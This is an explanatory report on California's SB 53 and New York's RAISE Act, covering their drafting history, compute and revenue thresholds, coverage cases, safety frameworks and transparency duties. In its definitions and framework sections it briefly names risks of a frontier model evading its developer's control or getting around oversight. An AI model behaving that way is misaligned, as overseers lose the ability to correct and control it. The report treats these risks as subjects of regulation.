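# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: state safety law for frontier AI in the absence of a federal statute

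## How California and New York came to regulate frontier AI

California was the first US state to pass a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models, and New York followed within three months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish information about the most severe risks of their models and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither lets a state official block a release on safety grounds. Congress has passed no comparable statute.

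Both laws are milder than the bills from which they grew, and their drafting history explains why they rely so heavily on disclosure.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text from the official source. The law defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples of foundation models.

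An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training uses a vast number of operations to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI processor of 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice, since real clusters run below their peak. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

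A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in ordinary speech. The risk must be both foreseeable and material, and it must stem from a frontier developer's work in developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. What the developer has to foresee is that this work will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

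- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engages, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in conduct that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

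Under these limits, ten separate incidents that each injure 20 people do not reach the threshold, however similar they are. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model falls outside the second item on the list, because a human is overseeing the model's conduct. New York has adopted the same elements and exclusions in its amended law, *S. 8828*.

### State power and the lapsed federal rule

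The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states, and leaves the rest to the states and the people. States have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety, so California did not need federal permission to regulate AI developers. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, however, valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can preempt state rules expressly, or by implication when they conflict with a federal statute or enter a field that Congress has reserved for itself. Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI safety when the two states acted, although the White House and some members of Congress were trying to block state AI laws.

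A federal reporting rule had existed briefly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. The reports went only to the government.

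President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order rather than a new statute. The compute threshold remained in state legislation.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It passed both houses in late August 2024. The bill (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of those models.

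The bill would have required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to training and to every copy of the model under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and evaluation. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds that determined which models were covered.

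The attorney general could seek injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. At the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he mainly objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether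 a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

Newsom remained open to state regulation when he vetoed the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The compute threshold also seems unlikely to have been the decisive problem. The law he signed exactly a year later uses the same 10^26 line and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so it too fails to cover small models. It differs from the vetoed bill in imposing lighter duties.

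### "Trust but verify" and the making of SB 53

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise the state. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill.

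Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, and argued that a state that knows little about a technology should first adopt policies that generate evidence about it. They proposed that the state trust developers by drawing on their expertise and having them publish information about their own systems, and verify that information through outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. They also favored reporting of harmful events after release, because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. They accepted compute thresholds as imperfect but necessary, provided that the state could revise or replace them.

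Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 already contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (9 July 2025), he announced amendments that added safety protocols and incident reports, and credited the working group for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, called the amended bill a "light-touch approach". The committee still proposed yearly outside audits of each developer's compliance with its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not revive the shutdown mandate.

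Amendments on 29 August and 5 September changed SB 53 and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, removed its audit requirement. A later California Legislature analysis lists other changes: the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, the whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors, and reports of risks from models that developers use internally became confidential instead of public.

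The definitions also changed, mostly becoming narrower. In the July version, a catastrophic risk could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a cyberattack counted even if the model only assisted in it. The final text requires a single incident and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Any theft of model weights was reportable under the July version, but the enacted version covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The casualty threshold, however, was lowered from more than 100 people to more than 50, which broadened the definition, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener where the number 100 came from.

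Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes to SB 53 came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but the senator's staff would not say who had requested each one. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, given the fight over SB 1047, but the public record does not link any deletion to a specific company.

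The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law follows the working group's recommendations closely on publication and incident reporting, but much less closely on verification. A large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but does not have to hire any.

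### New York's bill and its rewriting

By then, New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. It cleared both houses on 12 June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), when Bores introduced the bill, he wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, get an outside review of it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. An early print from the New York State Senate contains yearly audits and a whistleblower section, but the version that passed had neither. Bores's office thought New York labor law already covered most of the whistleblower provisions.

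The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June was still stricter than SB 53. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of ...", defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct. Coverage depended on spending on computing power, not revenue, and extended to some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

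Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill that changes it. Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she criticized the bill for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

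The RAISE Act's sponsors lost the deployment ban, the coverage of distilled models, the spending test and most of the fines. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72-hour period also starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They gained a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) to administer the law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that this office has broad power to write rules, while the California agency that oversees SB 53 has none. The sponsors also won smaller changes in wording. A New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks, while a California developer must describe how it "approaches" them. How much those words add will depend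 on the attorney general and the courts.

The table follows the main provisions that dropped out or shrank.

| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | SB 1047 required them yearly from 2026, and a draft of SB 53 from 2030. SB 53 has none. | An early draft required them yearly. The bill passed in June 2025 had none. |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 required it. SB 53 does not. | Neither the early draft nor the bill as passed required it. |
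| Liability | SB 1047 allowed damages, including punitive damages. SB 53 relies on civil fines for breaches of its safety duties. | The June 2025 bill allowed injunctions as well as fines. The amended Act provides only for financial penalties. |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | SB 1047 had one. SB 53 does not. | The June 2025 bill had one. The amended Act does not. |
| Maximum fines | SB 1047: 10% of training compute cost, then 30%. SB 53: $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in a draft. | $10 million, then $30 million, in the June 2025 bill. $1 million, then $3 million, in the amended Act. |

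Lawmakers introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, it passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed and replaced the main text of the December law and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. DFS has already opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by that date, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Until then, the Act does not require any developer to give New York a safety framework or an incident report, and SB 53 is the only one of the two laws that companies must follow.

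## Which companies and models the laws cover

Both laws use computing power to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue to determine whether it is a large one. The main criticism of these tests is that neither depends on what a model can do.

### The compute and revenue tests

A company can be a frontier developer even if it never releases its model. The definition in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts the computing power that a developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company is a frontier developer from the first day of a training run planned at 3 × 10^26 operations. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording.

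The model must also be a foundation model. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside both laws, even if it were trained with 10^27 operations, because its developer did not design it for general output.

The $500 million revenue test in both statutes counts all gross revenue, including revenue from outside the state and from products other than AI. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory that sells nothing is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $501 million a year. Neither statute defines control, so it is uncertain whether an investor with a large minority stake and some influence over the board counts as an affiliate.

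A company's revenue in the preceding calendar year determines its status. A developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 will take on the heavier duties on 1 January 2027. Startups can spend billions of dollars before they earn much, so a developer with a very large training budget may stay in the lighter category for some time.

| Subject | Duties of all frontier developers | Further duties of large frontier developers |
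|---|---|---|
| Publication | A transparency report with basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | A frontier AI framework, and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in each transparency report |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state | None |
| Internal use of models | None | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
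| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make no such statement about compliance with the framework |
| Employees (California only) | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Registration (New York only) | None | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs |

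Giving a model to an outside group mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send a model to testers without publishing a transparency report.

### Further training that crosses the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it. The model is below the threshold, so the developer has no obligations under either law unless it has another model above the threshold. If it then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the new version.

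Further training makes up about 18 percent of the total in this example, which is a realistic share. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute went into this later stage, up from about 1 percent when governments first introduced compute thresholds.

The result is less clear if a different company does the further training. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify its weights. According to Curl, SB 53 seems to count the original training as well as the fine-tuning. If so, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting a large enough Qwen model for customer service.

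Airbnb has a counterargument, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". On this narrower reading, if one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, neither company would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model is above the threshold. The broader reading avoids this gap, but under it large retailers, banks and travel companies that do no frontier research could face the heaviest duties.

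### A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue

A frontier developer with $400 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents, publish the basic transparency report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to adopt a frontier AI framework, summarize its risk assessments for the public or the state, or register in New York.

The remaining duties are hard to enforce. SB 53 authorizes civil penalties only against large frontier developers, and the law firm Davis Polk describes New York's enforcement powers the same way. If this company concealed an incident, neither state's attorney general could fine it under these laws. But California's whistleblower rules do apply to it, so its safety staff could sue if it punished them for speaking up.

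If a parent with $150 million in revenue bought a frontier developer with $400 million, the combined $550 million would make the developer a large frontier developer, which is subject to heavier requirements.

### A capable model distilled to below the threshold

Distillation can produce a small model that performs nearly as well as a much larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and then uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 3 × 10^25. If only the smaller model's own training counts, it reaches less than a third of the threshold. In that case, the developer can release the smaller model without a transparency report and does not have to report incidents that involve it alone, though SB 53 encourages doing so.

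New York's original Act would have covered a smaller model distilled from a larger one if the compute used to make the smaller model cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that the 2026 amendment removed that rule. Curl suggests that California may need to count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total, because otherwise a company could train a large model, distill it and release only the small one. He accepts that officials would find the compute difficult to trace.

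If the developer shrinks the large model by removing some of its weights and retraining the rest, the state has a stronger case for counting all the compute, because both statutes include compute used for material modifications to "a preceding foundation model".

California's whistleblower rules cover more models than its reporting duties do. They apply to foundation models of any size, so a frontier developer's safety staff are legally protected when they report a catastrophic risk from a distilled model.

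### A foreign open-weight model used in New York

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. For example, if a company based abroad earns $2 billion a year, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, the Act would cover that model once a bank in Manhattan downloaded it and ran it on the bank's own computers.

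The bank is not a frontier developer because, as DWT explains, the term excludes companies that only use, host, license or build on other companies' models. The duties therefore fall on the foreign company, which may not know that the bank is using its model.

The company may also have to register, but this is less certain. The registration rule applies to large frontier developers that themselves develop, deploy or operate a model in New York, and the company could argue that it released the weights elsewhere. The state could reply that the company deployed the model when the bank downloaded it, because to "deploy" a model includes making it available to a third party for copying.

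The same model would be outside the law if its training used 8 × 10^25 operations, and New York might have trouble establishing which figure was correct. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, according to Curl.

### Territorial reach and exemptions

The RAISE Act requires only one link to New York, so a company that is based in Texas and trains its model there is covered if it offers the model to New Yorkers. SB 53 has no territorial clause, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. That presumption matters little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California, but it could help a developer with no presence in California. The US Constitution separately limits both states' power over conduct elsewhere.

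New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium with its own computing center. The university exemption does not cover commercial work, or universities in other states whose models operate in New York. California has no academic exemption. A private university there that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and could be a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeded $500 million. Few universities can afford a training run of that size, so the difference has mattered little in practice so far.

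New York's RAISE Act also leaves out government laboratories, because it defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

### New York's ownership disclosure

New York, unlike California, also requires large frontier developers to identify their owners. Each must file a disclosure statement with the new office in DFS before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's business names, its main address, its New York offices and three contact people.

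A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. Beneficial owners are the people or entities who enjoy the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent. Few large listed companies have an owner with that large a stake, so the rule will reveal much more about the investors behind private laboratories than about the shareholders of Google or Meta.

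Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act does not specify whether the ownership information will be public.

### The companies covered in 2026

No official list of frontier developers exists yet. The first will probably be the one that DFS must publish, which will include only large frontier developers that have filed.

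Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. 張's Chinese-language news article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) also names Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither article gives compute figures. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much compute they used in training.

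Other companies are harder to classify, because a company can have one of the world's best models and still fall outside both laws. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven companies with frontier models in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sexton used "frontier" to mean the state of the art, which is not the legal test. The memo cites data from the research group Epoch AI, whose researchers had counted at least 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025 but believed only a handful had passed 10^26.

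### Whether computing power measures danger

The 10^26 threshold began in the debate over California's SB 1047 as a convenient way to approximate the generation of models after GPT-4, which most supporters wanted the bill to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding links this number to catastrophic risk. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that a threshold divides developers into two groups even though most risks increase gradually.

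The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, whereas dangerous abilities may become apparent only during training or later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the rule burdens very few businesses, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute thresholds but acknowledge that a test based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities.

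Their main objection comes from a change in how companies improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a question before answering. It performed better with more computing power and time to work on an answer. Neither state counts this inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to have covered it.

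No existing compute threshold anywhere creates duties based on inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The paper also cites four techniques by which a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing parts of other models;
- expanding an existing model;
- using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

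As one remedy, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training and inference compute in a single score, a weighted sum of their logarithms. This score would estimate capability better, but it would be a worse legal test. Inference compute depends partly on how customers use the model, so a developer could not be sure of its score before release.

A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a frontier model trained with 10^26 operations would have used about 6 percent as much compute as the frontier models of two years later. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above the threshold by 2030. The revenue test limits this problem, since small companies with such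 models have only the lighter duties, but it does not extend the laws to capable models below the threshold.

Counting the operations can be difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run after a failure. They also ask how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release, since all its later use might then be training. Neither statute settles these questions, and California and New York could answer them differently. Checking a developer's count would be even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical method in existing regulation for confirming the figures that developers report.

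### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI laws to companies based on their spending, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an example that lawmakers could change.

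Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank manages its risks badly, which is why much of banking law applies to the institution as a whole. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A rule that applies only to individual large models could miss all of these dangers.

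A spending test would cover different companies than the state laws do. A startup that spends $1.5 billion on AI research and earns $100 million would fall under the sample rule, but it would have only the lighter duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A hotel group with $10 billion in revenue and a small AI budget would be outside the sample rule, but under the broader reading of the state laws, it could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model.

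A spending threshold has weaknesses too. Officials would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as AI research, and companies could dispute those decisions as they could a compute total. A developer that found a much cheaper way to build dangerous models might stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and that legislators can follow those changes more easily.

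SB 53 and the RAISE Act already combine the two approaches. Training a frontier model brings a company under the law, but a large developer's framework must also cover its cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use of models. Curl suggests a further compromise for California, which would count all the compute used to make a model, including another company's, but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That rule would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

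### Who can change the definitions

An early California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology, according to a later Assembly analysis.

The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the definitions are simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026.

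Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope, but argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating the definition of the frontier. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

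New York's DFS office must recommend any updates to the Act in a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2028. It can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements, and its rulemaking power might also allow it to explain how developers should count compute or what "control" of an affiliate means. The Act does not expressly allow it to change the definitions, so changing the 10^26 threshold would probably require a new statute.

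The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models, and officials can designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities, as Sexton notes. Neither state agency can do this for a distilled model, however capable it is.

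## What developers must publish, and how their own promises bind them

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and a frontier AI framework, which describes the company's general approach to catastrophic risk. Each company writes its own rules in its framework, and the law requires the company to follow them, but neither state sets a standard for how safe a model has to be.

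### The frontier AI framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the company must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- its use of national, international and industry standards;
- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
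- the safeguards it applies in response to the test results;
- its review of those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report;
- its protection of unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
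- the internal governance that makes staff follow the framework;
- catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A developer must address all ten subjects, but the law does not prescribe an answer on any of them. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 in May 2026. On outside evaluators, the framework states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so OpenAI could release a model without any outside test and without breaking that commitment.

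The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need the state's approval, so it can weaken one of its own safety rules as long as it explains why. SB 53 does not specify whether the old or the new version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

The duty to explain changes still helps outsiders judge them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' published policies shortly before SB 53 took effect, found that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable update from a weakened commitment when a company gives no change log or reasons.

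New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe the same ten subjects "in detail". If a company writes only that it tests its models for dangerous hacking abilities and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, it has arguably described an approach, as California requires. That statement would be harder to defend in New York because it names no tests, thresholds or safeguards. DFS could also use its rulemaking power to require developers to send it their frameworks.

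Most companies will probably try to use one document in both states. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises developers to check whether they can reuse their existing frameworks. A shared document would have to meet New York's stricter standard of detail, which could benefit Californians too.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but not whether the model is dangerous.

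A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If its tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, it would have to summarize that result, but it would probably not have to publish the test questions or the evaluators' own report.

The developer can put all this in a system card or model card, a document that describes a new model and the tests the company ran on it. The largest companies published such cards before 2026, so the law mostly requires them to continue what they already did. Developers instead send summaries of risks from internal use to the state confidentially.

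A developer has some control over when it owes a new report, because its own framework explains how it decides that a model has changed substantially. An example is the dispute over Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

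The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think update. Gallagher writes in an essay for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

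If that suspicion is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it. Whether that would violate SB 53 depends on whether the model counts as new or substantially modified under the law, and Google's own criteria would probably matter a lot in deciding that.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may remove material from a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. For example, a company might black out the steps testers used to get a model to design a toxin, and note that it removed them for public safety.

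Neither law requires an official to check redactions before publication, although the five-year rule preserves evidence for a later dispute. The redaction rule also covers less than it seems to. The risk section of a transparency report consists of summaries, and a company that leaves a detail out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the omission.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, limits what such a summary can leave out. The ban also covers statements outside official documents, so it could apply to an interview or a social media post.

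A developer has a defense if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive, relying on a test from the previous year, tells a conference that none of the company's models can help with biological weapons, when newer results on the company's servers show that at least one can. The executive spoke in good faith, but a court might well find the statement unreasonable.

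### The cost of a precise promise

If a company promises in its framework to withhold any dangerous model until independent testers confirm that its safeguards work, it clearly breaks the law by releasing one without that test. Had it promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the same release would not be a clear violation. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and the laws do little to discourage it apart from New York's demand for detail.

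Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). He added that a company must communicate honestly about the plan, and may change it but not violate it.

Anthropic's conduct is the clearest sign that companies respond to this incentive. Since 2023 it had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. SB 53 therefore does not oblige Anthropic to keep the detailed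 promises in its voluntary policy.

In February 2026, with version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic also dropped its core commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It urged Anthropic to reverse that decision but credited the company with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits.

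Competition explains the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment better than SB 53 does, since the company had already moved its legal obligations into a separate document. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as another reason that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Legal penalties for breaking such a rule would add to the pressure, so a strict promise might make a company less honest in its testing unless someone outside the company checked the tests.

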